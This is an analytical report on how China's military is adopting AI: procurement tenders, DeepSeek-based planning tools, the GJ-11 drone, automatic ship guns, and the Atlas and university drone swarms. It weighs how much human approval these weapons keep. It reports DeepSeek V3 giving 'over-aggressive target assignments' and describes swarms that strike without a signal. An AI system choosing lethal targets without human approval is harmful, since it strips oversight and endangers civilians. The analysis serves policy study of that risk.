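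According to Cheung and Lau's summary, Chinese military researchers found that V3, now an old DeepSeek model, sometimes produced unstable or risky tactical advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments". An officer who had to approve each assignment could catch some of these errors. A tender could require that approval, but McFaul and Bresnick do not report whether this tender did.

### Advice for commanders

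The PLA has also asked for decision support systems. According to Probasco and colleagues, it wanted software that follows world events, predicts how they will develop and helps commanders plan a response. They suggest that the PLA's distrust of its officers' judgement adds to the demand.

A decision support system leaves the formal decision to a person, so these tenders fit the position in PLA Daily, in which AI drafts the options and the commander chooses. But how much influence the commander has depends on details such as whether the program presents one plan or five and whether it shows the evidence for each. Probasco and colleagues do not give these details for the planning tools.

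Speed can also reduce the commander's influence. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they thought would take a conventional team of planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. An officer who spent one minute on each scenario would need almost a week without sleep to review them all. In practice, the officer would see a handful and have to rely on the software to select them.

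According to Recorded Future (2025), an American intelligence company, a state-owned defence research institute applied in December 2024 to patent a way of training a military language model on reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and public material. The institute wanted the model to support every phase of intelligence work and improve decisions during operations. An officer who doubted the model's conclusion might have to check it against evidence that the same model had processed.

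The PLA has continued to seek hardware for such uses. A November 2026 report by two US House committees cites procurement records for servers that can run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models in a command system, according to a short news item, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). An order for servers is unlikely to include rules about approving attacks, because the PLA can decide later what the software may do.

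In network security, some of the requests did distinguish between human and machine roles. Probasco and colleagues found requests for displays that help human operators notice anomalies and make better decisions, and for software that collects data on network activity and automatically defends the network when it discovers a vulnerability. Blocking the wrong computer is far less serious than killing the wrong person, so these requests are a poor guide to the PLA's rules for weapons. But they show that a PLA buyer can specify in a tender whether a person or a program should act.

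### What nobody has counted

Probasco and colleagues did not count the tenders by technique or military task, because some contained too little detail and others covered several tasks. They also did not count how many tenders require human approval, a log of the software's decisions, an abort function or a legal check. They quote no such requirement for a weapon or a targeting system, but the tenders may still contain them, because the study was not designed to look for them.

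Such requirements could easily exist without appearing in the study. It was written to inform American policymakers about what the PLA may soon be able to do, and a requirement for a confirmation button would add little to that. Some of the documents in the collection are announcements of planned purchases or requests for price quotations, which may be too brief to cover design. A buyer might also put the rules for operators in a technical annex that only bidders receive.

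A general rule could also make it unnecessary to repeat the requirement in every tender. American buyers, for example, can rely on the US directive on autonomy in weapons without copying it into each contract. According to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive requires testing and evaluation, and humans must be able to intervene if a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways.

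American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. An American tender that never mentioned human approval could therefore comply with that policy, so the same omission from a Chinese tender would not by itself show lower standards. However, the American policy is set out in a public directive, whereas none of the procurement studies cites a Chinese equivalent.

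The CSET study offers weak evidence about what the tenders contain. Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington talk to Beijing about the responsible use of decision support systems, and they hope for minimum technical standards. Chinese tenders that already required human approval would have been useful examples, so the researchers would probably have mentioned them if they had noticed many. They would have had an even stronger reason to quote a tender for software that attacks without approval, since it would have been among the most alarming documents in the collection, but they quote none. It is therefore fairly likely that the tenders they read closely did not openly request such software. However, they had set aside most of the tenders for robots and autonomous vehicles, where such requests would be most likely to appear.

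CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice about an article in The Diplomat that highlighted the centre's research, describes PLA-linked research into lethal drone swarms for urban combat with "minimal human oversight". That research may never lead to a purchase, and CSET's study of tenders quotes no request for such a swarm.

CSET could do the missing count, since it used documents that are no longer online. It could search for *ren zai huilu* (人在回路), the Chinese for "human in the loop", and for the words for confirming, aborting and recording. A keyword search alone would mislead, because engineers also use the phrase for simulators with a person at the controls. A better method would be to draw 200 targeting tenders at random and read each one in full. If none required human approval, the researchers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of the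 targeting tenders in the collection did. Private annexes or general rules might still require it.

### Patents and technical standards

Reuters reporters used the phrase "little human intervention" to describe the two dozen or so drone documents they found, and it covers very different abilities. A drone that attacks without human help raises far more legal questions than one that only keeps its distance from neighbouring drones. Reuters does not report how many of the documents, if any, describe an attack without approval.

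One of the patent filings comes from Beihang University in Beijing, which is known for military aviation research. The university is using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions about "low, slow, small" threats, a military term for drones and light aircraft. Light aircraft may carry civilians, so a defence against both needs a way to tell them apart. Reuters does not report whether the patent assigns that task to a person.

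Patents are a poor source of evidence about human approval. Applicants have to explain what is new about their inventions, and asking an operator to press "confirm" is not new, so a patent may not mention it. A PLA tender is also evidence that some military unit wants a product. Patent applicants don't need a customer, so a university patent may be evidence only that an engineer had an idea.

Some Chinese patents do deal with the operator's side of the system. *Cluster unmanned aerial vehicle instruction execution-oriented batched state management method* covers collecting time-stamped reports from a group of drones and sorting them by the command that prompted them. *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster instruction control and return monitoring method and system* covers software that builds the operator's controls from a configuration file, which also sets rules for checking commands. Both concern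 drone control in general, so they are not evidence of what the PLA requires, but they suggest that Chinese engineers could add human control with little extra work. An investigator could use the time-stamped reports to reconstruct an attack, and a buyer could have an abort command added to the configuration file, so technical difficulty would be a weak excuse for leaving out either function.

A standard would be more informative than a patent because it can apply to many products. In September 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, issued a series of standards on how unmanned systems perceive, decide and act together. The general requirements in the volume on overall architecture, CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), begin with a clause on autonomy. Such a clause could limit autonomy or require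 more of it, so its presence is not evidence of a rule on human approval. The PLA, which has its own military standards, also did not issue the series.

The strongest support for human control in these studies comes from technical papers, not tenders. According to Cheung and Lau, institutions that favour DeepSeek still want the PLA to verify its claimed benefits and add oversight that preserves human authority. Some analysts warn that AI reasoning nobody can inspect could weaken human oversight and make it harder to hold anyone accountable in lethal operations.

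Supporters of wide use recommend "federated verification", watermarks for tracing, and multifactor authentication (a stricter form of login). These measures would help protect the model against tampering and unauthorised users, but would not make an officer look at a target before approving an attack.

### From a published tender to a working system

These studies cover only tenders that the PLA chose to publish. The CSET studies contain no classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system among the 9,000 tenders. The PLA presumably orders missiles and large combat drones through other channels. A requirement for human approval would matter most in the documents for those weapons.

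Many of the public tenders are also experiments. Budgets are small and deadlines are often only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA is trying out many ideas without expecting each one to succeed. A unit that is still finding out whether an algorithm can recognise a submarine has little reason to specify who will approve a torpedo launch, and it could add that requirement later if it developed the software further. But Buchan reads Article 36 as requiring legal review even at the experimental stage.

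An award notice is firmer evidence than a tender because it shows that the PLA chose a supplier, but it doesn't show that the supplier delivered working software or that any unit uses it. Probasco and colleagues could not establish whether the proposals led to solutions that the PLA adopted, and McFaul and Bresnick make no comprehensive claims about adoption. In November 2024, the PLA issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosive hazards, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them.

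The short deadlines show when many of these projects should have ended. A supplier that began work in December 2024 with six months to finish was due to deliver by about June 2025. The PLA has since had well over a year to adopt, change or abandon the results.

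## Weapons and command systems seen in service, drills and exports

A weapon that has flown, sailed or fired in public is better evidence than a tender, which shows only what the PLA wanted to buy. Someone has built the weapon, and reports on it usually include some account of who controls it. Nearly all these accounts come from Chinese state media, which choose what to film, or from manufacturers trying to sell the weapons. Foreign analysts mostly work from the same footage.

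The footage doesn't show how a weapon makes its decisions. Kania (2020) pointed out in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that it is hard to tell from a drone's appearance how much it does by itself and how much a person controls remotely. The table therefore sorts the systems by how strong the evidence is that the PLA has them, and separately lists what Chinese sources say about the people involved.

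| Evidence | System | Reported human role | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | GJ-11 stealth drone | Operators control the whole flight from a cabin | Who approves the target |
| In service | Type 1130 ship gun | None reported for the gun itself | When crews let it fire automatically |
| In service | AI for air defence on the frigate Qinzhou | None reported | Whether the software advises or fires |
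| Used in drills | Armed robot dogs | None reported | Who aims and shoots |
| Demonstrated | Atlas drone swarm | One operator for up to 96 drones | Whether anyone approves each attack; whether the PLA has bought it |
| Demonstrated | Military university's drone swarm | One soldier for more than 200 drones | How many flew at once |
| Advertised | Norinco P60 vehicle | Works "autonomously" in combat support | Whether it is armed or in use |
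| Sold abroad | Wing Loong II and CH-4 drones | A remote pilot | How the PLA would use similar aircraft |

### A stealth drone with a crew

The GJ-11 is a stealth drone that carries its bombs internally and can attack air defences. Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) summarises a 9 November broadcast by state-run China Central Television (CCTV). Operators control the entire flight from a command cabin, which a transport aircraft can carry to the front. Their training sessions typically last more than six hours. CCTV credited a first-round hit in the drone's first live-fire strike to two operators, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, working with their comrades.

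This is the most detailed public account of people controlling a PLA drone, but it leaves out who chose the target, who gave permission to fire, and whether the drone could have finished the attack alone. CCTV was also profiling some of the air force's first female drone operators, so it had a reason to focus on the crew rather than the software.

Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute in June 2026, described the GJ-11 as having a high degree of onboard autonomy for navigation, electronic warfare and strikes. CCTV's description suggests closer human control, since it said that operators in the cabin send instructions to manage the aircraft's attitude, meaning its angle in the air. The two descriptions are compatible if the drone flies itself between instructions.

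The evidence that the drone is in service is stronger. In autumn 2025, satellite images showed GJ-11s in what TWZ's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows* called "at least a semi-operational state". Army Recognition's *China showcases GJ-11 Dark Dragon at UMEX 2026* places three of them at Shigatse airport in Tibet between 6 August and 5 September that year. According to Global Times, an air force film released that November showed that the drone had entered service. Mako still described it as in operational testing seven months later, but service and testing can overlap.

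The November film shows a GJ-11 in formation with a J-20 fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare aircraft. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) describes audio in which a controller on the ground or in a radar aircraft addresses the J-20 pilot and refers to the drone by its own callsign. The Defense Post judged that the drone appeared to fly autonomously or semi-autonomously, without any complex teamwork. An autopilot can hold a drone in position beside a fighter, and the film shows no attack, so it provides little evidence about who decides to fire.

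In Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026), the Chinese commentator Song Zhongping said that true unmanned wingmen with highly advanced AI were still under development and "not yet a reality". He distinguished them from drones that a crewed aircraft controls. Commentators in that newspaper usually have reason to praise Chinese weapons, so his admission is credible. This makes it more likely that people direct the GJ-11's attacks for now.

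That control might not extend to everything the drone carries. In the same article, Zhang Xuefeng, another commentator, said that its weapons bay could hold loitering munitions, small drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. Such a munition works much like a guided bomb if the crew picks the target before release, but if the munition selects the target itself, the crew has approved only a search, not a specific target. Zhang did not say which the air force intends.

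### Ship defences that fire by themselves

PLA warships have carried weapons with an automatic mode for years. One is the Type 1130, a rapid-firing 30 mm gun that destroys incoming missiles close to the ship. According to StrategyPage (2015), a military news site, it fires automatically at incoming targets once the crew switches it on. CGTN (2026), the international arm of Chinese state television, calls it the last line of defence of the Type 055 destroyer and praises its ability to track several targets, but does not mention who approves the shots.

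Guns of this type are automatic because people react too slowly. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers three kilometres in roughly nine seconds, and an officer who spent that time studying a screen could lose the ship. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the US Navy created its similar guns for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". The Chinese gun is therefore not a sign of unusual recklessness.

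The gun's automatic mode shows that the PLA does not have a person approve every shot. In this mode, the gun is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense. The crew controls it only by switching it on, setting the area it covers and switching it off. This is easier to justify at sea than in a city, because civilian craft rarely approach a warship at the speed of a missile. The settings matter when, for example, a light aircraft strays towards a destroyer, but the PLA has not published them.

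Reports from drills include a little more about the role of people. Seawaves carries an account from CCTV's military channel of training by the frigate Ningde, in which the main and secondary guns opened fire in succession "following the commander's order". This is a rare explicit statement of human authority over a weapon. But the order may have authorized fire against a whole group of targets, and the account does not specify whether any gun was in automatic mode.

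In another live-fire drill, in the South China Sea, the frigates Tongliao and Chenzhou shot down a group of target drones. A commentator on Huanqiu's military channel credited most of the hits to the Type 1130. The channel's September 2025 report describes the ships' radar locking onto the drones and the 30 mm guns opening fire, but it doesn't mention an order to fire. This omission doesn't establish whether anyone gave one, since an editor may have cut it to keep the story short.

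The navy commissioned the frigate Qinzhou in May 2025. Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the navy is enhancing the ship with an AI algorithm that reveals blind spots during air defence. It cites an official military website, which cited state media. Majumdar's report for the defence publisher Janes, *China reveals enhanced sensors, ASW role for Type 054B frigate*, traces similar claims to Global Times and CCTV. Both foreign reports therefore rely on Chinese state media and do not independently confirm the claims. Majumdar also presents the AI tools as part of the whole class's design, so they may not be a later upgrade to this one ship.

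According to Majumdar, the tools are meant to reduce blind spots in both detection and engagement, and the ships have a "flattened" command structure. Fewer layers of command could mean that the captain sees the radar picture sooner, or that fewer people look at a target before the ship fires, or both. If the software predicts that an approaching aircraft will pass through a sector the missiles cannot cover, it might alert an officer, recommend turning the ship, or hand the target to a gun that fires automatically.

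Any of the three would reduce an engagement blind spot, and Chinese state media have not specified which one the software does. The ship has the equipment for the third. TWZ's *This Is China's New Type 054B Frigate* reports two different close-in weapons on the class, which the reference page *Type 054B-class (Jiangkai III)* identifies as a 30 mm gun and a short-range missile launcher.

### Robot dogs and attack drones in drills

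State media images show Chinese forces using armed robot dogs in military drills, according to a Reuters review of PLA documents published in The Jerusalem Post. The robots came from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer that did not respond to Reuters' questions about its work for the PLA. The review does not describe who aimed or fired the weapons.

Remote control is the simplest explanation. The soldier in the PLA's 2025 border patrol video held a controller, and a rifle on a four-legged robot needs no AI if someone aims through its camera and fires it. But a photograph would look the same if the robot recognised people by itself and the soldier only had to confirm. Experts told Euronews for *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) that the extent of China's military AI remained unclear despite public displays that included robot dogs.

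Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) conclude in *PLA Watch 14* that the PLA has moved drone warfare from one-off exercises into its annual training requirements. They describe CCTV footage from 4 January 2026 in which a navy unit faced several waves of "suicide drones", which destroy themselves in hitting a target. The drones represented the enemy in this drill, which tested the ships' defences, so it is poor evidence of how PLA operators would control such drones in their own attacks.

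### The Atlas swarm and the 200 drones

Atlas is a drone swarm system from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). It consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CETC showed the launch vehicle at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. On 25 March 2026, state television broadcast what it called the first demonstration of the full process, from finding a target to hitting it.

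CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the state broadcaster's release for foreign media, describes a range test of the Atlas drone swarm system against three similar-looking targets. Atlas carried out reconnaissance, "autonomously identified" the command vehicle among the three, opened the launcher and sent out drones at three-second intervals. Once airborne, the drones locked onto the vehicle and struck it. One launch vehicle holds 48 fixed-wing drones, which can carry cameras, jamming equipment or explosives, and one operator can control up to 96 drones.

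An engineer, Zhang Wei, announced on film that the swarm had identified the command vehicle and added, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." He was plainly claiming that the machine chose the target and would carry out the attack, but a person may still have approved it. In CCTV+'s account, the identification came before the launch, so someone could have checked the choice and given the order in between. The film also shows an operator at work and a screen with a "designated target", but CCTV+ does not report whether the operator or the software designated it.

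The producers used how little the person had to do as the selling point. They may have left out an approval step because it would have weakened that message, or because none existed. Either way, nobody presented human approval to a foreign audience as a strength, even though China's diplomats have been recommending human control to other governments since 2018.

The test also did little to show whether the drones could comply with the law of armed conflict. CCTV+ does not report what the other two vehicles represented, and it mentions no civilian object on the range. Picking out a command vehicle from lookalikes shows that the software can find the more valuable target. A test of distinction, the rule that attackers must tell military targets from civilian ones, would have included a bus or an ambulance among the three vehicles and shown what the drones did when unsure. CNA's *PRC Concepts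 for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), an American study of Chinese military writing, discusses the potential role of swarms in a landing on Taiwan or a blockade of the island. Distinction would matter there because the island's ports and beaches are close to large towns.

CCTV+'s report does not establish that the PLA owns Atlas, and the launch vehicle in the film carries CETC's logo. The claim about one operator also varies between accounts. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* quotes Global Times as reporting that one command vehicle can control up to 96 drones. A vehicle may hold several people.

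On 20 January 2026, two months before the Atlas film, a CCTV defence news programme showed a test of a larger swarm. This one does have a direct link to the PLA, whose National University of Defense Technology ran the test. Foreign outlets soon reported that one soldier could control 200 drones, and in April Military Times wrote that one soldier had "supervised some 200 of the autonomous vehicles at the same time".

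The Chinese broadcast was more guarded. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which relies on the South China Morning Post's account, reports CCTV's claim that one person "can control" over 200 fixed-wing drones, even if several vehicles launch them at once. That claim describes the system's capability and doesn't establish that more than 200 drones flew during the test, or that one soldier controlled them. The footage showed more than one researcher watching the status of "multiple drones" on a screen.

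CCTV described the operator as controlling the drones, while Military Times described the operator as supervising them, which is probably closer to the truth. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, cautioned that one person could not manage 200 flight paths and would be supervising automated processes. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that every drone carries an "intelligent algorithm" and that the drones coordinate through "autonomous negotiation". They can switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack. In the published remarks, Xiang does not say who decides that a drone should switch to attack.

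### How one person could control 96 attacks

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how long one operator could need to control a drone swarm by approving each target. Suppose 96 drones each find a different target at the same moment, and the operator needs ten seconds to look at each picture and confirm the target. Approving them all would take 16 minutes. For 200 drones, it would take more than 33 minutes. Even at two seconds per picture, the 96 approvals would take over three minutes, by which time many of the targets could have moved.

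An operator could still approve each target separately if there were fewer targets than drones. Some of the 96 drones would carry cameras or jammers, and several armed drones might attack the same vehicle. If 48 armed drones attacked 12 targets, four to each, the operator could confirm all 12 in two minutes. The Atlas film showed only one target, which would have taken seconds to approve. But if one operator's drones strike dozens of different targets at once, the operator must be approving the attacks in groups or in advance, or only supervising.

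When an operator approves targets in groups, the screen might show a car park with 12 vehicles marked in red, and the operator presses one button to approve attacks on all of them. Formally, a person is in the loop because they have approved every attack. But if one of the 12 is an ambulance, the operator has to notice it in a crowded picture where the software has marked every vehicle as a target.

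Approval in advance means that a commander decides before launch where the drones may search, what they may attack and for how long. Armies already use artillery this way, and it would meet the demand made in PLA Daily that the commander make the final decision. But unlike a shell, which falls where the gunner aimed it, a drone chooses a particular vehicle after the commander has given approval. Refugees may have entered the area since then, perhaps in trucks like those on the target list.

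If the operator only supervises, the drones choose and attack targets unless the operator stops them. This form of human control is called having a person on the loop. An operator who watched each of the 96 drones in turn for ten seconds would see any one of them only once every 16 minutes, so most attacks would happen while the operator was watching other drones. A single command to halt the whole swarm would help only after the operator noticed that something was wrong.

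A Chinese official could truthfully describe all three arrangements as human control. As long as the operator can stop the drones, none of the arrangements meets all five conditions in China's proposed ban, so the demonstrations do not contradict China's position. They do show that this position allows a weapon whose operator never looks at most of the people it kills.

In its article on Atlas, Army Recognition argues that autonomy keeps a swarm together when human control of dozens of aircraft would be "too slow, too fragile or too limited". This is true of flying, since no operator can keep 96 drones from colliding. But software need not also choose the targets, because a swarm could avoid collisions by itself and still wait for a human's permission to attack.

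### When the signal disappears

Human supervision also needs a working radio link, and Chinese developers are preparing for that link to fail. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes CETC engineers from a 2026 CCTV video about a swarm of 96 drones controlled by one person. "Even with zero signal," the engineers said, the drones "still know how to complete the mission together" and can "operate entirely on their own without human controls".

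Of the published statements about named Chinese systems, this one comes closest to contradicting the promise that people can suspend a weapon at any time, because nobody can suspend a swarm that receives no signal. If the swarm's mission includes finding and attacking new targets, it does not meet China's 2022 description of an acceptable weapon.

The engineers may have meant something narrower. If a person has already chosen the target, drones that lose contact on the way to it resemble a missile after launch. To "complete the mission" could also mean photographing an area. A swarm that can carry on alone might also have a setting that sends it home, and the commander might be required to use it. The statement is a manufacturer's boast on state television rather than a design document. Hosford finds it somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian companies claim similar abilities, but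 those companies are also advertising.

Xiang, the researcher at the PLA's university, described a similar ability more precisely. When an enemy interferes with the signals, the drones can plan their own flight paths and carry out "swarm coverage searches". The description covers searching but not attacking, and it leaves out the point that matters most for human control, which is what a drone does when its search succeeds and it cannot report back.

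The military has a strong reason to want this. DroneXL reports that Russian jamming at first neutralised 90 per cent of the Ukrainian drones that pilots steer through an onboard camera. Chinese officers plan to jam enemy drones too, so they will expect enemies to jam theirs. On the programme about the frigates' drill, Zhang Xuefeng recommended jamming hostile drones' control links and satellite navigation to make them fly aimlessly.

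At least one Chinese designer has claimed that a weapon can respond safely to trouble. Kania quotes the designer of the GJ-1, an older armed drone in the air force, as calling it "highly intelligent" and able to land by itself when it meets unexpected conditions. One would expect such a feature if people are to stay in control, but it also saves an expensive aircraft. Engineers would have less reason to build a way to retreat into a small attack drone that destroys itself on impact, and the published accounts of Atlas and the university's swarm do not mention such a feature.

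### Systems known mainly from advertising

In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that uses an AI model from DeepSeek. According to Reuters, the vehicle can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. Communist Party officials promoted it in press statements as an early example of military use of DeepSeek. Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its review had been built.

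"Combat support" usually means work such as carrying ammunition, scouting or evacuating the wounded. A self-driving vehicle loaded with shells raises more questions about road safety than about targeting. The P60 is therefore weak evidence about autonomous weapons, unless Norinco has fitted it with a gun that fires without a person's approval. Reuters does not report that it has.

Landship Information Technology, a supplier that integrates AI into military vehicles, including Norinco's, makes claims that go further than Norinco's. In a February 2025 white paper promoting its services, the company wrote that its technology could rapidly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft to execute operations. Such a system could show a gunner a target within seconds. Reuters' summary of the paper doesn't mention a human decision between identifying a target and executing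 an operation, but sales material often leaves out intermediate steps.

At the cheap end of the market, Hosford found a small company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertising an AI module with "autonomous target recognition" for a quadcopter that attacks by flying into its target. The product is a simple loitering munition, or the AI module for one. The module may only draw a box around a vehicle for the pilot, or it may steer the drone for the last few hundred metres after the pilot has chosen a target. Hosford thinks the company is probably seeking PLA contracts, which implies that it may not have any.

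Larger missiles show the same range of possibilities. Kania quotes a senior designer at a state missile company who expected future cruise missiles to have "a very high level of AI and autonomy". Commanders would be able to control them in real time, give them extra tasks in flight, or fire and forget them. The same missile would have all three modes, so a photograph of it on parade wouldn't show which one the PLA would use. In 2020, Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met the PLA dictionary's definition of an AI weapon, which is one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. If the PLA has put a swarm like the one in the Atlas film into service, it would come close to meeting that definition.

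### Armed drones sold abroad

Chinese drones have seen far more combat than the PLA has. The Wing Loong II, from the state aircraft maker AVIC, and the CH-4, from the state space company CASC, can fly for many hours and fire missiles at ground targets. Mako writes that Chinese armed drones have reached dozens of states and more than a dozen conflict zones, and that they cost far less than Western models. According to Kania, CASC has opened CH-4 factories in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia.

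China's export drones, such as the Wing Loong, are mainly remotely piloted, and their makers stress that people stay in control of them. That claim is believable for the aircraft already sold, but the officer who fires belongs to the buyer's air force and follows the buyer's rules. If a Wing Loong hits a wedding, the strike is evidence about that air force's targeting, and perhaps about China's choice of customers, but not about how a PLA crew would have acted.

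Chinese engineers designed the exported drones so that a pilot decides when to fire. They had little alternative, because no software at the time could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian. Many of the buyers were also fighting rebels who could not jam the satellite link between pilot and drone. Neither condition would hold in a war between China and the United States, so the export record is a poor guide to what the PLA would want in such a war.

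The PLA flies drones closely related to these. Its GJ-2 is a version of the Wing Loong II, and the editor of a Beijing aviation magazine described the newer GJ-3A to Global Times as an enhanced and enlarged Wing Loong. The air force could therefore use them the same way, with a pilot approving each shot, but China has not published the rules its pilots follow.

The Chinese state could impose legal conditions on arms sales when it licenses exports. A sale requires approval from the State Council and the Central Military Commission, along with certificates in which the buyer states who will use the equipment and for what purpose. Chinese authorities present this system as proof of responsible conduct. The certificates can help stop a government from passing drones on to a militia, but they don't ensure that the named user will check for civilians before firing.

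It would be better evidence if China had turned down a customer over a record of unlawful strikes, or stopped deliveries after such a strike, since it would have given up money and influence for the sake of people the law protects. Mako cites no such case. Kania attributed China's success in this market partly to price and partly to its willingness to sell to militaries that American companies could not or would not supply. A factory abroad also weakens the licence as a check, although the factory may still depend on Chinese parts.

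Some Chinese companies have advertised more autonomy than the Wing Loong has. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese companies were offering Middle Eastern buyers drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for targeted strikes. Kania thinks he probably meant a drone made by Ziyan. A month earlier, the Chinese delegation at the United Nations had called for a binding treaty "to prevent automated killing by machines". The advertising may have exaggerated what the drone could do. But a government worried about automated killing could have told the company to stop the advertising, and there is no public sign that the Chinese government did.

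Mako sees little reason to believe that China will show restraint when it has more autonomous weapons to export. China's sales so far have been of remotely piloted drones, so they do little to test that forecast. A harder test may be coming, since the United Arab Emirates is looking for partners to develop wingman drones and China displayed a scale model of the GJ-11 at the UMEX 2026 arms fair there. If a sale follows, China could make the licence conditional on a person approving every strike. The buyer would have to know about such a condition, so it would be harder to keep secret than an internal PLA order.

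## Competing reasons for keeping humans in control

Even if China does require its foreign customers to have a person approve every strike, outsiders would not know why. The PLA's reasons for keeping people in control of its own weapons are also unclear. It may have operators fly the GJ-11 from a cabin because a bomb could kill civilians, because the party does not want an aircraft attacking without orders, or because the software still makes mistakes. Outsiders cannot tell from the cabin which reason matters most, but that reason would affect the PLA's choices in a war and as its software improves.

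### What each reason predicts

Suppose a program reports a missile launcher parked beside a market, and an officer has to approve the strike. The officer's main task depends on why approval is required. If the reason is to apply the law of armed conflict, the officer has to estimate how many people are in the market and judge whether destroying the launcher justifies the likely deaths. If the reason is to keep the party in command, the officer has to check that headquarters has authorised the attack. If the reason is that the software is unreliable, the officer has to check that the object really is a launcher. Once software recognises launchers better than people do, this last check only wastes time, but the other two are still needed.

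| Main reason for human control | Where authority should sit | What the person should check | What should happen as software improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or moral concern | With someone who knows what is around the target and can get legal advice | Civilians nearby, and whether the expected harm is excessive | Approval remains wherever civilians are at risk |
| Party control | At the top | Whether the order comes from the proper authority | Leaders keep their authority; junior officers may lose theirs |
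| Distrust of machines | With whoever is best at catching errors | Whether the software is right | Approval fades, starting with the tasks software does best |

Better software might remove some of the legal reasons for keeping humans in control, but not all of them. If software could tell soldiers from civilians more reliably than a tired conscript, a lawyer might stop asking for a person to check. Proportionality would still require a person to judge the target's military value. Someone who thinks it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide to kill would keep a person in control however good the software became.

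### Ethics as loyalty

The case for party control starts with the PLA's view of ethics. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, argued that the PLA treats military ethics as a political subject, rooted in Marxism and Xi's thought and guided by the party. On this view, an officer behaves ethically by following the party's guidance. The PLA's ethics training is meant to produce brave, selfless and loyal soldiers. PLA writers rarely discuss ethics for its own sake, and they worry about recruits who care too much for money, individuality and their phones.

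The white paper claims that China is strengthening education in the ethics of military AI. If the courses are of the kind Metcalf describes, they could spend most of their hours on obedience. They could also cover the law of war, since a 2016 Chinese book that Metcalf quotes includes it among the ethical questions the PLA has to settle.

Metcalf thought the PLA's main problem with AI weapons was how to combine autonomy with control. The operator of an autonomous weapon hands control to the software at some point, and Metcalf wrote that PLA doctrine did not accept this handover. Metcalf expected the PLA to keep using AI to improve its existing forces for the time being. But it would be surprising, Metcalf thought, if the PLA did not field lethal autonomous weapons once it had solved the control problem to its own satisfaction, whatever China said in public. Four years later, the swarms that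 Chinese developers demonstrated in early 2026 look like attempts to solve this problem, since one person stays in charge of each swarm.

Metcalf found only a handful of PLA texts on the ethics of AI, and none of them discussed the party at all, which fits poorly with the party-control explanation. Metcalf suggested that the party's role may go without saying, and Lim gives a similar reason for the scarcity of party language in PLA Daily. They may be right, but the explanation is then hard to test. Counting mentions of the party cannot settle the matter if texts support the explanation whether or not they mention it. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, who read more widely, did find party leadership among the principles behind the debate.

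Several of the texts on AI discuss the law instead. In a 2021 debate in PLA Daily, one writer, Liang, predicted that unmanned systems would eventually conduct nearly all combat, with very few human casualties. The other, Hong, replied that people must keep the "right to fire" and recalled the many civilians whom American drones had killed. Metcalf notes that Hong's argument rests on the law of war, not on anything peculiar to the PLA's idea of ethics. American drones are a convenient example for a Chinese military newspaper, but an odd one for this argument, because human crews decided when those drones fired. The deaths therefore show that a person's approval does not by itself protect civilians.

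In the same year, Zhang and Yang, two researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, examined the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons in PLA-funded work. They worried about whether an algorithm can tell targets apart, how to weigh military need against collateral damage, and who is responsible when no human decides to kill. The first two worries correspond to the legal principles of distinction and proportionality, which makes the article some of the best evidence of legal concern inside the PLA.

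But all of its references were to foreign publications. Metcalf explains that recommending policy is the party's prerogative, so a PLA researcher who has a concern will often summarise Western scholars who share it. A less generous reading is that the two were only reporting what Westerners think. Reliability was also an important reason for their proposed remedy. They called a combination of humans and machines the "current optimal weapon system" because it keeps the safety and stability of human judgement while gaining the advantages of automation. That combination may no longer be optimal when the machines improve.

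### Distrust of the machines

Chinese specialists have written at length about how little they trust military AI. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles published from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discuss obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

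The writers hope that AI will let China match or overtake the American military, but many doubt the technology as it then stood. They complain that no one can explain its recommendations, that it performs badly in unfamiliar conditions, and that an enemy can fool it with doctored inputs. Testers cannot try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Training data is another weakness, because some of the PLA's records exist only on paper and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. A weapon trained on those exercises may behave differently in a war.

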